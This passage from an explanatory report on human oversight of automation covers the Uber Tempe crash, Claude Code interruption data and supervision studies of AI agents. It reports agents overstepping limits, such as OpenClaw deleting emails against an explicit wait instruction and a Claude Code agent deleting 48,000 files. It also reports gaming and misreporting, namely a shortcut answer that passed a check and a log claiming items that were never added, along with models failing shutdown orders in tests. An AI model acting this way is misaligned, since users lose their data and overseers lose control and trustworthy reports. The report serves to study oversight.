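| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The car never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Its software discarded the record of where she had been whenever her classification changed, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. The software also didn't assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

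By the time the car detected the danger, avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the car to wait one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car gave no alert during that second. When the second ended, the car still couldn't avoid her within its braking limit, and the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

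The car's changing classifications were a measurable sign that it couldn't identify what was in front of it. But Uber had not set a threshold at which these changes would trigger a request for help, so the car made none.

An earlier alert might have given the operator time to prevent the crash. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted the operator that it was ending automated driving, and the operator took control three seconds later. According to the NTSB's braking figures, the car could have stopped in time if full braking had begun about 2 seconds before impact. If the car had sounded an alert at the first change in classification, 5.2 seconds before impact, an operator who began full braking three seconds later would have had about 0.2 seconds to spare. But alerts at every such change might be so frequent that operators would learn to ignore them.

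The operator could also have stopped the car without an alert. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times.

A newer car might have warned the operator about looking away, but perhaps too late. The monitoring system in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator warns drivers who look away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch. The operator's last look down lasted about 5 seconds, so this warning would have come at about the moment the operator looked up. A second rule limits total time looking away to 10 seconds in any 30, and might have triggered sooner.

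The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber's supervision. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The operator had driven this route in automated mode 73 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Saunders and colleagues calculated that as an agent improves, a person has to watch it for longer to catch each error. The research cited by the NTSB suggests that the person is also less likely to notice the error.

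The SUV came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could work without the automated driving system signaling uncertainty or the operator paying attention. Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, stopped its own software from delaying emergency braking, and put a second operator back in each car.

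### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic compared how often its coding agent, Claude Code, asked questions with how often users interrupted it in 500,000 sessions. Both became more common as users' goals became more complex, but questions increased faster and outnumbered interruptions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as evidence of some calibration, but cautions that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. In a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

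Experienced users approved more actions automatically and yet interrupted more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have less reason to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. But in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. The counts therefore don't show how many errors either side caught, and they can't include errors that both sides missed. (Claude also did the sorting, because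 privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.)

In California's cars, by contrast, people started most of the stops. The difference probably has more to do with the two jobs than with how well the machines detect their own limits. A test driver is supposed to watch the road constantly and take over at the first doubt, whereas a programmer can let an agent work, do something else, and correct the code later. Claude also has many reasons to stop that a car doesn't, such as needing a password.

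The rise in automatic approval may remove less protection than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A user who has stopped reading the prompts loses little protection by turning them off, and may gain some by watching the work instead. The interruption figures suggest that some users do this, but they don't show whether the people who stopped approving each action are the same ones who started watching more closely.

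### What a supervisor can see

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh did fieldwork on supervision in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. Like Sterz and colleagues, they argue that a working pause button is not enough if the person supervising can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

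In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers were close enough to the right ones to pass. The team found only by reviewing its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at nearly the average speed. Someone who checked only the result would have missed the shortcut, which could give a badly wrong answer with another fly.

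Another task required an agent to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, had a quick way to check the labels. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their lines on a graph don't rise and fall at opposite times, something has gone wrong. The graph is much easier to monitor than a full record of the agent's actions. Ryo also described an error the graph wouldn't reveal. Two of the programming languages used number video frames differently, one from 0 and the other from 1. An agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one frame, yet the code still runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible.

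The laboratory's scientists generally review the agents' work afterwards instead of watching it live, so these cases show what a careful review can find, but not how many errors a person would have stopped in time. Watching live would probably be harder. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents' log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute.

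Agents often provide summaries to save users this reading, but the summaries can hide errors too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps as it works. They could edit its plan or take over the browser at any point. Even so, 16 of their 31 attempts at three set tasks ended with a wrong result, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. On the hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, they got the wrong result in ten of twelve attempts.

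One participant ordered food through the agent. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The mistake was visible in the browser, but the participant trusted the log. A person who supervises an agent by reading its log can come to believe any errors in it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve participants, people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The groups were small, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the results are a reason not to judge a display by how confident its users feel.

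### Agents that deleted without asking

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue saw this happening and told it to stop, but couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

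Nothing in this account suggests that the agent had any doubt. Yue had given it a fixed approval step, but only as an instruction that it had to remember. SmarterArticles suggests that the agent didn't ask because it lost this instruction when it condensed a large inbox to fit its working memory. The same setup had worked for weeks on a much smaller test inbox, but that would have been a poor test for a failure that occurs only when there is too much mail.

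When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This answer is weak evidence of what the agent registered at the time, since Passi and Singh point out that models' explanations of their own actions are often incomplete or wrong.

The failed stop also shows that the method of stopping an agent matters. A message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent reads and follows it, but shutting down its program on the computer doesn't require its cooperation. Some models have also failed to obey shutdown orders in laboratory tests.

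SmarterArticles also reports on thousands of test runs by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Agents went beyond the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of those runs.

Even a stop that works perfectly can come too late. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) summarizes a TechRadar report from September about a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. The summary doesn't mention any doubt on the agent's part beforehand, when the user noticed, or whether anyone tried to stop the agent. At about 480 files a second, a user who took 10 seconds to notice and another 5 to press stop would already have lost about 7,200 files. If the agent had asked before the first deletion, that could have saved all the files, as could a backup or a rule that blocked mass deletion.

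Most of what software agents do is easier to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and an average over so many routine steps is little guide to how bad the worst ones could be.

### What EU law will require

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must have a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected behavior, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

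The Tempe crash shows why the law has to require more than a stop button. The operator could have ended automated driving with a working knob, or by braking or steering, but wasn't looking at the road. The requirement that a system stop in a safe state also matters. If an agent has deleted the originals but not finished writing the copies, its manager needs a stop that finishes or reverses the current step.

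Article 14 doesn't specifically require a system to ask for help when it is unsure. A provider could therefore comply even if its agent never asks, as long as people can supervise and stop it effectively.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that only tidies an inbox or an office's files would normally fall into neither group, so even then Article 14 wouldn't require it to have a stop button.
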